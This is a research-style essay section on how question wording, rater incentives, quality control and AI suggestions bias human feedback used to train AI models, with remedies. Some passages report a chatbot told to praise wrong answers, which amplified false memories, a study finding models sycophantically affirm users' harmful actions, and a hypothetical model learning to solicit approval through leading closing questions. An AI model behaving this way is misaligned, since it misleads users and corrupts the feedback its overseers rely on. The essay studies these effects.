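The argument from accuracy also holds only when the question has an answer that the model can get right. Raters are the authority on which of two condolence messages they prefer. A model may predict their choice well, but if they see the prediction before choosing, the developer can't tell whether it was correct or persuaded them. If raters answer before they see a suggestion, the developer at least has a record of what they thought without it.

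### Raters who secretly use AI

A developer can hide a suggested answer and compare the results. That doesn't work if raters get suggestions from a chatbot in another window.

Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors who worked on OpenAI's models. Two said contractors had been fired for using AI, and one of the three said this happened all the time. One admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

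These accounts show that the practice exists, but not how common it is. OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, and outsiders don't know how many of them use AI without getting caught.

Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, tried to measure how much workers used AI for a different kind of task, summarising medical abstracts. They studied 44 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. *Some Crowdworkers Are Using ChatGPT to Generate Data*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes signs of ChatGPT in their text. The researchers estimated that AI had done between 33 and 46 per cent of the work, according to Equity Mates' *The People Paid to Train AI Are Outsourcing Their Work to AI*. Writing a summary takes much longer than choosing between two answers, so those people had more reason to use a chatbot than many raters do.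 The estimate also comes from a small group doing one task, and may not apply to contractors in 2026.

Catching raters who use AI is difficult. Internal instructions that Cox obtained tell reviewers not to use AI detectors, because they are unreliable, and not to tell raters what made them suspicious. Reviewers look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI, and work completed very quickly. Most of these signs appear only in written comments. A rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better and then clicks "A" leaves no writing to examine, and can wait before clicking so as not to seem too fast.

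*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) lists other countermeasures, such as disabling copy and paste, showing the text as an image, and telling people not to use AI. Studies suggest that these reduce AI use but do not end it. Current models can read images, so people can get around the first two by giving a model a screenshot.

Checking for agreement may make the problem worse. Suppose a fifth of raters secretly copy their answers from the same chatbot, and it gives them all the same answer. In about 10 per cent of panels of three, at least two members will be using it, so its answer will win the majority vote. Those raters will also agree with each other unusually often, so a developer who keeps the raters with the highest agreement could end up keeping the ones who use AI.

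Cox also heard from a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. Random choices mostly add noise, but answers copied from a chatbot reproduce the chatbot's biases. Some of OpenAI's contractors check whether ChatGPT's replies are too flattering. If they use ChatGPT to make that judgement and it mislabels a reply as acceptable, the reply may be recorded as approved by a human.

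## What the asker expects

Interviewer bias is the effect of an asker's expectations on how they ask and on what people tell them. It often produces leading wording, but a developer can write a neutral question, hide every suggested answer and still reveal which answers they hope for.

Suppose 100 raters answer "Which answer is better?" and split evenly between A and B. The project manager expects A to win, so she returns the 50 votes for B with the note "Please double-check this one." If a fifth of those raters switch, A wins 60 to 40. If she had sent the note to everyone, about ten raters would have switched each way and the result would still be a draw. Although the question and the note were both neutral, questioning only the votes she doubted added about 0.4 to the gap between the Bradley-Terry scores, as much as the question about thoroughness did in the earlier example.

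An interviewer can do the same by repeating a question only after an unwelcome answer, or by sounding pleased with a welcome one.

### Interviewers with false beliefs

Most experiments on interviewer bias involve young children, who are more suggestible than adults, so the percentages from these experiments are a poor guide to how often raters would give the answer the asker expects. The experiments are more useful for showing how an asker's expectation influences the answer.

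In 1990, Pettit, Fegan and Howie sent two actors dressed as park rangers into preschool classes to ask for help finding a nest for a bird. During the visit, one actor knocked a cake onto the floor. Two weeks later, interviewers questioned the children. Some interviewers knew what had happened, some knew nothing, and some had false information from the researchers. All were told to find out what happened without asking leading questions.

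Even so, 30 per cent of the interviewers' questions were leading, and half of those were misleading, according to the Committee of Concerned Social Scientists' *Amicus Brief for the Case of State of New Jersey v. Michaels* (1994), a summary of research for a court. Interviewers with false beliefs asked four to five times as many misleading questions as the others. The children agreed with 41 per cent of all misleading questions. The warning may have failed because a false belief makes a leading question hard to recognise. Someone who thinks a dog knocked over the cake can ask "What colour was the dog?" and regard it as an ordinary question.

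Ceci, Leichtman and White tested a similar idea with preschoolers who had played a game that involved touching. A month later, an interviewer received a one-page report of what might have happened. She had to begin by asking for the child's own account, much as the NICHD protocol recommends, and could then ask questions in whatever way she thought would get the most accurate answers. When her information was correct, the children made no false reports. When some of it was wrong, 34 per cent of the three- and four-year-olds and 18 per cent of the five- and six-year-olds confirmed at least one event that had never happened. Some children denied these events at first but gave in when she kept asking, and someone who read only the end of the interview would think they were sure.

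The committee was not a neutral source, since it was arguing that interviewers had contaminated the testimony against Kelly Michaels, a nursery worker accused of abuse. But the transcripts it quotes show the same behaviour outside the laboratory. When one child said "wasn't hurting me" and "I like her" about Michaels, the interviewer replied "I can't hear you" and moved on to what Michaels had supposedly done in the music room.

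Newer studies use computer-generated children, which lets researchers give every interviewer the same case. *Associations between emotions and psychophysiological states and confirmation bias in question formulation* (Segal, Bakaitytė and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier analysis of 2,084 such interviews. Interviewers who assumed at the start that abuse had happened asked more of the questions that guidelines discourage. They were also more confident in their conclusions and less likely to be right, even when they had as many relevant details as other interviewers. This is a correlation, and hasty people may be quicker both to assume abuse and to ask poor questions.

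In their own experiment, Segal and colleagues recorded the faces and heart rates of 60 psychology students, who each interviewed two of these avatars. The students showed more anger just before closed questions than before open ones. The researchers conclude that emotion can drive confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. This conclusion goes well beyond the data, because a closed question need not be biased. They also cite a study in which people who watched interviews rated those that were actually more suggestive as less suggestive and more appropriate. If that holds generally, a like-minded colleague who reviews an interview will catch few leading questions.

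### Praise and disappointment

The experiments with false beliefs show that expectations change how people ask. Other studies assigned interviewers a way of asking questions and measured how it affected the answers.

In *What Did the Janitor Do* (Thompson, Clarke-Stewart and Lepore, 1997), 56 children aged five and six watched a man posing as a janitor either clean some toys or play with them. An hour later, his "boss" and then an experimenter interviewed each child in one of three ways: neutral, incriminating (suggesting that he had been playing on the job) or exculpating (suggesting that he had been cleaning). Children in neutral interviews were consistently accurate. By the end of the suggestive interviews, the children's accounts uniformly matched what the interviewer had suggested, even when it was false. The children kept to these accounts when their parents asked non-leading questions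 about the janitor, both that day and a week later.

The committee's brief adds details from a 1989 report of the research. When the second interviewer contradicted the first, most children changed their story again to suit the second. The children's answers to their parents suggest that they were doing more than trying to please whoever was in the room. A fifth of the children also made mistakes about factual details that no interviewer had made suggestions about, and these mistakes fitted the interviewer's version of events.

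The janitor study can't separate the effect of the interviewer's attitude from that of the wording, because the slanted interviews contained many leading questions. Garven, Wood and colleagues (1998), in *More than suggestion*, came closer to separating the two. They took techniques from transcripts of the McMartin case, a prosecution of preschool staff in California in the 1980s, and used them to question preschoolers about a man who had visited their classroom. The rate of false accusations was 17 per cent among 30 children who heard only suggestive questions, and 58 per cent among 36 children interviewed with the McMartin techniques, which added social pressure and rewards.

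Garven and Wood (2000) then looked more closely at reinforcement, which means praising or otherwise rewarding the answers an interviewer wants and discouraging the others. For *The Effects of Reinforcement on Children's Mundane and Fantastic Claims*, they interviewed 120 children aged five to seven.

| Type of false claim | Without reinforcement | With reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wrongdoing by the visitor | 12% | 35% |
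| Fantastic events, such as leaving school in a helicopter | 5% | 52% |

The children had probably learned which answers earned approval, since it is hard to believe that altered memories produced half of these answers about fantastic events. Yet they repeated their claims in a second interview after the reinforcement had stopped, so a neutral question does not necessarily undo the effect of earlier approval.

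Openly withdrawing the suggestion may work better. In *Lie for Me*, an interviewer asked 54 children to say that a chemist had broken a test tube. None of them had seen or mentioned this, but 34 said it. A week later, after hearing that the first interviewer had made mistakes and led children to make them too, only about a third of the 34 repeated the accusation. The study doesn't show how many would have dropped it without the correction.

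### Why some line-ups are blind

Police line-ups create the same problem with adult witnesses. An officer who knows which person is the suspect can reveal it with a glance, or by saying "take your time" when the witness picks someone else.

Suppose that a line-up has six people, the suspect is innocent, and the witness remembers nothing and guesses. The chance of picking the suspect is one in six. If the officer responds to any other choice with "take your time", and the witness takes the hint and picks one of the remaining five at random, the chance doubles to one in three:

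1/6 + (5/6 × 1/5) = 1/3

In a blind line-up, the officer who deals with the witness doesn't know who the suspect is. The officer may still say "take your time", but can't say it only to witnesses who pick someone other than the suspect. If every witness hears it and chooses again, a guessing witness's chance of picking the suspect goes back to one in six. The officer also can't reply "Good, that's him", which might make an unsure witness sound certain in court.

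Blinding the person who runs a line-up doesn't fix other faults in it. If the witness described a man with a beard and only the suspect has one, the line-up still suggests the answer.

### How raters learn what a company wants

Raters seldom meet the person who wants the data, but they can learn a good deal about that person's opinions from quality control, and they have reason to pay attention. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. The median wage was $15 an hour, and 86 per cent worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. The report also covers unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work. Workers who answer a union's survey may be unhappier than most, but anyone working under these conditions has good reason to work out which answers are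 safe.

Many projects mix in test questions with a "right" answer set in advance, to catch people who click at random. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) used two such questions in a study of driving. In one, a car drove normally in the first video and hit a guardrail in the second. In the other, the second car ran a red light. The researchers excluded people who did not strongly and confidently prefer the good driving. After all their checks, they kept 146 of 259 participants.

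Few attentive people would prefer a car that crashed to one that didn't, so failing a test question that asks them to choose between the two is a fair sign of carelessness. But if the question asks which of two condolence messages is better, a rater can fail it by having different taste from the developer. A rater who sees the "correct" answer after each failure can learn the developer's taste and apply it to the remaining questions, and the developer may then mistake its own taste for the public's.

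Dismissing raters who disagree with the majority can distort the data even if nobody changes an answer. Suppose 70 per cent of raters always prefer gentle replies and 30 per cent always prefer blunt ones. A rater from the larger group will agree with a randomly chosen colleague about 70 per cent of the time, and one from the smaller group about 30 per cent. If a company drops everyone whose agreement rate is below 50 per cent, all the remaining raters will prefer gentle replies.

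A bonus for agreement also gives people a reason to change their answers. If a rater earns ten cents for matching a random colleague and expects 70 per cent of colleagues to choose A, choosing A is worth seven cents on average and choosing B is worth three, whichever answer the rater thinks is better.

These effects are plausible, but the experimental evidence is mostly indirect.

| Practice | Closest evidence | Plausible effect still to be shown |
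|---|---|---|
| Test questions with a set answer | Dandekar and colleagues lost 44 per cent of their participants to quality checks | Raters learn the company's taste and apply it elsewhere |
| Dismissal for disagreeing | In simulations by Ghafouri and colleagues, filtering raters by consistency flipped some majority labels | Raters hide minority opinions to keep their jobs |
| Bonuses for agreement | Beck and colleagues found that a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference | Raters report what they expect others to say |
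| Examples in the guidelines | In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement | Examples pass on opinions the developer did not mean to impose |

Like prescriptive questions, these practices are easier to defend when the company openly wants raters to apply its policy.

### What raters believe about the system

Raters may also change their answers because of how they think those answers will be used. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested this in five studies using the ultimatum game. In the game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Neither gets anything if the second player rejects it, so turning down an unfair offer costs that player money. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU, the researchers' university.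 The researchers told some participants that their decisions would teach an AI to play.

Those participants were consistently more likely to hold out for a fair share, even at a cost to themselves. They kept doing so after hearing that their decisions no longer trained anything.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that people change their behaviour to instil the routines they want in an AI. But the change persisted when there was no longer an AI to teach, which fits that explanation poorly, though participants may have formed a habit by then. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool acknowledges that people may not have been thinking about future consequences, and the researchers did not ask about motives. Being told about the AI might simply have made participants think the study was about fairness.

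Whether this spoils the data depends on what the developer wants the model to do. Players who were setting an example would teach the wrong thing to a model meant to predict how people bargain, but they might be more useful than ordinary players for training a model to bargain as people think it should.

People's beliefs about what a system can do also affect their feedback. Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a video of a simulated car driving safely, a second group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third group no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, in which one car was faster and the other more cautious. People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious car more than those who had seen the safe drive. The effect was small but statistically significant (p = 0.015), and neither group differed significantly from the one that saw no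 video.

The researchers think this is because raters imagine what the car will do next. Driving along a cliff edge is a good way to save time only if the car never slips. But participants who watched a crash and then had to write about which skills the car needed might also have guessed that the study was about safety.

A crash video can be evidence as well as a hint, and Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters ought to have accurate beliefs about the system. They prove a limit on the harm from a wrong belief. If a rater misjudges the long-run value of one action by δ, the trained system's expected return falls short of the best achievable by at most:

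δ / (1 − γ)

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, an error of 2 points could lead to a loss of up to 20 points. The proof assumes that the rater applies the belief without mistakes and that training follows every preference exactly.

In another experiment, simulated raters judged an agent that had to cross a small grid with cliffs and could slip, moving at random. When the agent slipped half the time, raters who knew this produced an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 from raters who thought it never slipped. When it never slipped, raters who knew this produced 7.92, compared with 3.47 from raters who expected it to slip half the time. But when it slipped 10 per cent of the time, raters who knew this produced 1.47, compared with 3.11 from raters who thought it never slipped.

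People may change their choices because they think an AI has predicted them. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants could take either a guaranteed dollar and a second box, or only the second box, whose contents depended on an earlier prediction of their choice. They gave up the dollar more often when the prediction came from an AI than from a random system. Over repeated rounds, their behaviour also changed how accurate the AI appeared. A rater's pay seldom depends on such a prediction, so the effect on ratings may be much weaker. Still, if a developer tells raters that a model is predicting their answers, those answers may change even if the predictions are hidden.

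### A chatbot that praised wrong answers

Like an interviewer, a language model can express approval, and it can do so to thousands of people at once. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. One group went straight to a memory test. The other three first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. For example, one question mentioned the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

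The second group answered on a form. The third answered the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script. The fourth answered to a chatbot that used a language model to comment on each answer and was instructed to agree and reinforce. If someone accepted that there was a car, the chatbot told them they were correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle, and called their attention to detail "commendable".

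| Group | False memories on the five points, same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions before the test | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and praised | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the form, so the comments apparently made the difference, rather than the use of a chatbot. The 36.4 per cent is the average share of the five points that people got wrong, although the paper sometimes describes it as a share of users. After a week, the gap between the praising chatbot and no questioning had narrowed from about 26 percentage points to 16, because the group that was not questioned made more errors.

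The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of praise, because the chatbot also repeated the false detail and built on it, and repetition alone makes misinformation more persuasive. Some people may also have deferred to the chatbot because they had been told it was a police chatbot. *The misinformation effect* (2026), an online replication of a 1978 experiment by Loftus, found a robust effect but attributed part of it to people giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

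An overlapping team found a similar result with a different task, which extends the 2024 result but is not an independent replication. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article. Some then read a summary or discussed the article with a chatbot, either of which could be honest or misleading. The misleading chatbot produced significantly more false recollections than the misleading summary. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* reports that the misleading chatbot also left people less confident in what they remembered correctly, and that the study tested only immediate recall.

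A chatbot that says less can help witnesses remember. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, researchers randomly assigned witnesses to a first interview with a carefully managed chatbot, a first interview with a person, or no first interview. A week later, both interviewed groups gave more detailed and more accurate accounts than the third group.

A chatbot's instructions may matter too. In *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), 28 people wrote a statement about a filmed robbery with help from either an ordinary GPT chatbot or one that followed an eyewitness protocol. People's sense of how clearly they remembered the event matched their actual recall better with the protocol. Those who used the ordinary chatbot judged the intruder more harshly. The study was small and had no group that wrote without AI, so it can't show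 whether either chatbot improved on working alone.

### When the model asks about its own answer

Chan's chatbot praised people because the researchers had told it to. Current models may do so without being told. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or harm. The study did not test interviewing, but a model with this tendency could easily approve of a rater's answer before the rater has finished thinking about it.

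The risk is greater when the model also asks people to judge its own work. Suppose a chatbot ends some replies with "What did I miss?" and others with "Glad that's sorted! Was this helpful?" The replies are otherwise equally good, but users approve of 60 per cent of the first kind and 70 per cent of the second. If the developer trains the model on those approvals, the second ending will become more common, even if nobody intends it. Training can produce more of these leading questions because they are part of the model's answers, unlike the developer's wording in the earlier examples, which favoured some feature of an answer.

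When a model ends its answer with a cheerful request for approval, a persuasive answer is hard to distinguish from a leading question. Users will see that ending in ordinary use, so it is part of what the developer wants them to judge, but it also asks for the judgment and hints at the reply. A developer who counts only the approvals can't tell whether the model has become more helpful or better at asking for praise.

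A milder version of the problem arose when Claude interviewed professionals for Anthropic about how they use AI. They were talking to an AI, which may partly explain why they described so much of that use as collaboration. Having a person ask a similar group the same questions would show how much the AI interviewer affected the answers.

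## Designs that lead less, and what they cost

Developers can limit most of these influences by changing what raters see, when they see it, or who knows the purpose of the question. Most of these changes take up rater time, and some are supported by much better evidence than others.

### An open question before the closed one

In this design, raters write a line about a reply before any buttons appear, so they haven't yet read the developer's categories. Interview research supports this order because it has found that people tend to answer open questions more accurately than closed ones.

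Written explanations take time, though. Crowd workers in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), a study of label errors, gave a two-way label, their confidence and a short explanation. They took 2 minutes 20 seconds on average, and the researchers rejected 49.2 per cent of the 2,363 submissions, often because the explanation was meaningless or obviously copied. Including the rejected work, each usable label took about 4.6 minutes of workers' time. But the explanations also let the researchers spot careless work that they would have missed with labels alone.

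Highlighting takes less effort than writing. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) describes a tool in which an expert reads answers from several AI systems and highlights or notes what matters. A language model then turns each note into a question and checks all the answers against it. In one example, an expert reading about avocados notes that their popularity has led to a rise in crime, and the model writes a question about how growing demand has contributed to crime in Mexico. The question assumes that demand did contribute, so an answer that disputes the link might get no credit. But the assumption came from the expert's note, and anyone who audits the results can trace it. Dietz presents a prototype but no experiment showing that it produces better judgments.

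### Permission to say "I don't know"

Under the NICHD protocol's ground rules, children may say "I don't know" and correct the interviewer, and they are asked to tell the truth. In *Developmental Differences in Children's Learning and Use of Forensic Ground Rules*, Brown, Lewis and colleagues (2019) taught these rules to 99 children, with an example and a practice question for each rule, before asking them about a safety lesson from a week earlier.

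Only 56 per cent of the children got all three practice questions right first time. In the main interview, 85 per cent of what they reported was correct. When the interviewers then asked them 16 suggestive questions, accuracy fell to 59 per cent, although the children corrected the interviewer about five times on average. Children who did better in practice were somewhat more accurate later, but their level of development predicted accuracy better. Every child learned the rules, so the study can't show how much the rules helped. Brown and colleagues also cite an experiment by Danby and others, in which practice made children say "I don't know" more often but didn't make them more accurate.

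For raters, the equivalent is a "cannot tell" button and another for "something is wrong with this question". A developer could let them practise by asking how serious the spelling mistake is in a reply that has none. Raters also have to be free to use these buttons without being discouraged or penalised. Jain and colleagues offered their fact-checkers the option "Can't confidently assess", but asked them to try to avoid it and counted it as a wrong answer.

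Some raters will press "cannot tell" to save effort. If a fifth of ratings come back that way, the developer needs 25 per cent more ratings to get the same number of labels. The developer can include a few easy items to identify raters who press it on everything. When a careful rater presses it on a hard item, the label the developer loses would only have been a guess.

### Answering before seeing a suggestion

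The form can hide a model's label until the rater has saved an answer, then reveal it and let the rater reconsider. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think first: a button that revealed the suggestion on request, and a 30-second wait. People looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that identified it correctly 75 per cent of the time.

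When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent across the three slower designs. They found the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent in the slower designs and 49 per cent among people with no AI. The three slower designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so this experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than simply waiting.

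In the first experiment in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people judged three criminal cases from witness statements. In one case, the AI's assessment was wrong and contradicted the witnesses. Of those who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66.2 per cent were right, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who judged it afterwards.

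The advantage disappeared once the first group saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or modify their answer. Only 43.2 per cent of them then gave the right answer, which was not significantly better than the 34.2 per cent in the group that had seen the AI's assessment from the start. Of the 74 people who had answered first, only 10 adopted the AI's verdict outright, while 32 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt. A second experiment with 260 people produced the same pattern. A developer who wants an independent judgment should therefore keep the first answer rather than overwrite it with the final one.

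Professionals also move towards a suggestion. Schroeder and colleagues thought crowd workers might be especially open to influence and left the study of experts to later research. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who had already made their own estimates moved them about halfway towards the AI's on average, and further under time pressure. Moving halfway is sensible if the AI is as good as the pathologist, but it makes the final estimate a poor test of the AI.

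Answering first could also make people stick to their own mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record an estimate, their evidence and their confidence before they see a model's output, but says nobody knows whether this reduces harmful reliance on the model or reinforces a wrong first estimate.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial with 70 doctors, gives this worry some support. Some doctors consulted an AI from the start and others only after answering. They scored 85 and 82 per cent respectively, which was not a significant difference, and doctors without AI scored 75 per cent. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI first did 8.9 percentage points better. They also took 631 seconds per case instead of 688, although that difference could be chance. Showing the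 AI's opinion early may therefore be better for someone who only wants the best final decision.

In the trial, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. Despite instructions to analyse the case independently, the AI included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of the sampled cases, compared with 3 per cent when it had not seen any. Developers can easily avoid this fault by giving the model the case without the rater's answer.

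A suggestion shown after raters have answered can still catch what they missed. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels what a text reveals about its speaker, showed raters the model's labels only after their own first judgments. The model picked up clues that people had missed, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which suggested that the speaker was vegetarian.

*Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for testing AI applications, uses a less demanding compromise. Reviewers see an AI judge's label from the start, but have to choose a label from the full list instead of clicking "approve" or "reject". Agreeing then takes about as much work as disagreeing. Reviewers have still seen the AI's label, so their choice is not independent.

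### Evidence in place of a verdict

Another option is to show raters the material behind a model's verdict without the verdict itself. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong, though the benefit faded as raters gained practice.

Removing the verdict isn't always best. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They chose questions so that the AI was right on 60 per cent of them, and showed everyone the AI's answers.

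| What people saw | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer alone | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| With the AI's explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| With the AI's probability for each option | 47.0% | 35.0% |

People can check an explanation of a logic question against the question itself, so the explanation may have worked much as quotations do for a factual claim. On visual puzzles, by contrast, people who saw the AI's explanation recovered from 16.2 per cent of its errors, the lowest rate of any group, though the groups did not differ significantly. In another puzzle experiment, explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate.

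The LSAT experiment had only 20 people in each group, and all of them used AI. It shows that an explanation can be better than a bare answer, but not whether people would have caught more errors alone. The sensible rule for developers is to show raters material they can check for themselves, but someone has to find that material and raters need time to read it.

### Two wordings at random

In a split ballot on safety, both groups of raters should judge the same replies. If 60 per cent say "safe" under one wording and 50 per cent under the other, the wording probably matters, provided that enough people answered. The number of judgments needed for each wording is approximately:

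n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With shares of 0.6 and 0.5, n is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 384. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the developer needs about 390 judgments per wording. To detect a difference between 55 and 50 per cent, the developer needs about 1,560, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of judgments required.

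The formula assumes that the judgments are independent. If each rater supplies several, a strict rater will be strict in most of them, so 20 judgments from one person tell the developer less than one judgment from each of 20 people. The usual correction is to multiply n by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of judgments per rater, and ρ measures how similar one rater's judgments are to each other, from 0 (no more similar than different people's) to 1 (identical). With 20 judgments per rater and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so the developer needs about 760 judgments per wording, from 38 raters. At one minute each, the 1,520 judgments for both wordings take about 25 hours and would cost about $380 in wages at $15 an hour, the median in the survey of American data workers. The answers can also serve as labels, so little of the money is wasted.

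Each rater should see only one wording, since someone who sees both may guess what the developer is testing. The test should also include many varied replies, because results from only a few may not apply to others.

If the two wordings produce different answers, the developer still needs an answer key to score both against before concluding which one is right. Finding no difference doesn't prove that the wordings are neutral either. The test misses one in five real differences of ten points, and "This is safe, isn't it?" and "You'd call this safe, wouldn't you?" might produce identical answers because they lead equally.

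### Hiding the source and the hypothesis

Hiding which system wrote an answer takes little effort, but other parts of the rating page can undermine it. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) had 100 raters compare AI answers with answers by real users of a discussion platform. The researchers randomised the order and didn't reveal which answer came from AI. But they asked on the same page which answer looked more like a real user's and which one the rater would prefer to like or endorse. Raters learn from the first question that one answer may be artificial, and their guess about which one could affect their preference, even though they were instructed to keep the two judgments separate.

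Collecting all the preferences before asking about authorship would be safer. The authorship answers would also show how well the hiding worked, because raters who can't tell the difference should guess right about half the time.

Supervisors also need to be blinded, for the same reason that police use blind line-ups. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the physicians who scored the cases didn't know whether a doctor or the AI had written each response.

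Coders can sometimes tell from the material where it came from. In the study of ground rules, the lead coder could often tell from the transcripts which group a child belonged to, so a colleague who didn't know the groups separately coded a tenth of the interviews. Coding a sample twice takes far less work than coding every interview twice.

A supervisor who doesn't know a project's purpose will also struggle to answer raters' questions. The project's designers can write the answers instead and send each one to all the raters. This is slower than replying privately, but it prevents hints from going only to raters whose votes someone didn't like.

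### Repeated items and planted errors

A developer can show the same item twice to see whether a rater's answers are stable. *ImageNet-D* (2024), which presents a test for image recognition, used this method with workers who checked whether pictures showed a particular object. Each task of up to 20 images included two that appeared twice, one obvious match and one obvious mismatch. The researchers discarded the responses of anyone who failed any of these checks.

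Discarding inconsistent raters is reasonable when the question has a clear answer, such as whether a picture shows a chair. If the question is which of two condolence messages is better, a careful rater may waver because the two are close, and removing that rater makes opinion look more settled than it is. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency between raters, so a developer can't use these traits to screen out inconsistent people. If many raters waver on the same item, the problem is more likely to be the item or the question than the raters.

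To detect a leading question, the developer has to change or remove the hint. Asking the same question again doesn't work, because someone who follows a hint on Monday will probably follow it again on Thursday, and the answers will look stable.

Planted errors test whether raters notice when a suggestion is wrong. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 educational videos alone, then showed them an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and 26 of these alterations were suitable for analysis. The raters knew the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had planted errors.

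The experts objected to 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct scores. Suppose the AI gets 100 of 1,000 scores wrong. At those rates, the experts would catch 44 errors and wrongly object to 90 correct scores, so only about a third of their objections would be justified. Real errors may also be harder to catch than the planted ones, because the researchers had removed any planted errors that the experts couldn't verify from the video.

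Even so, the errors they missed did little damage to the scores. The experts revised about 65 of their 312 scores beside planted errors, and only about 11 of those moved towards the false score. Answering first gave much less protection in the experiment by Agudo and colleagues, possibly because those participants had to decide again while seeing the AI's assessment, whereas the experts' original scores stood unless they chose to change them. Keeping the first answer by default favours what the rater thought alone, so it suits a developer who wants an independent judgment.

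Planted errors deceive raters, so raters should agree beforehand that some suggestions may be tests. The developer must keep the false labels out of the training data. The errors should be rare, since a rater who keeps finding them may start rejecting correct suggestions, as the sceptics did in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

### From better labels to better models

None of the experiments in this section trained a model on the answers. Tests of answering first, showing evidence without a verdict, and planting errors measured only labels or decisions. Studies that repeated items or hid sources did so mainly as a precaution, and didn't measure what would have happened otherwise. The evidence for ground rules comes from children's testimony and doesn't cover labels for AI.

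Kern and colleagues trained classifiers on labels collected with different layouts, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues inferred a game's scoring rules from answers to different questions, and Scheurer and colleagues trained a model on people's written comments. But none of them tested whether asking an open question first, or mixing several wordings, produces a better model than asking one closed question.

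A model may not improve as much as its labels do, since a few biased labels can do more harm than many random errors. To find out how much a design improves the model, a developer would have to collect labels for the same replies with two designs, train a model on each set, and compare the models on a test that favours neither design.

### Rewriting a safety-rating screen

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a charcoal barbecue can heat a tent, and the chatbot says this is fine with the flap open. This advice could kill someone because burning charcoal gives off carbon monoxide. A rater sees the reply under the heading "Help us confirm that our new model is safe", next to the label "AI safety check: SAFE". The question is "This reply is safe, isn't it?" The form has a large green "Yes" button and a small grey "No" button, which opens a compulsory text box.

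The table shows how a developer could rewrite this screen. The times are invented, and assume that the original takes 30 seconds.

| Change | What it removes | Seconds added |
|---|---|---|
| The heading becomes "Judge this reply" | The hint about which result the company wants | 0 |
| The question becomes "Is this reply safe or unsafe to follow?", with "unsafe" defined as likely to cause serious injury | The push towards "yes", and some disagreement about what "unsafe" means | 3 |
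| The buttons have the same size and colour, their order varies between raters, and the compulsory text box goes | The extra work of saying "no", and any consistent advantage for the first button | 0 |
| Raters can also choose "cannot tell" or "something is wrong with this question" | Forced guesses | 2 |
| Before the buttons appear, the form asks "What, if anything, would you tell the user about this reply?" | The influence of the developer's categories on the rater's first thoughts | 30 |
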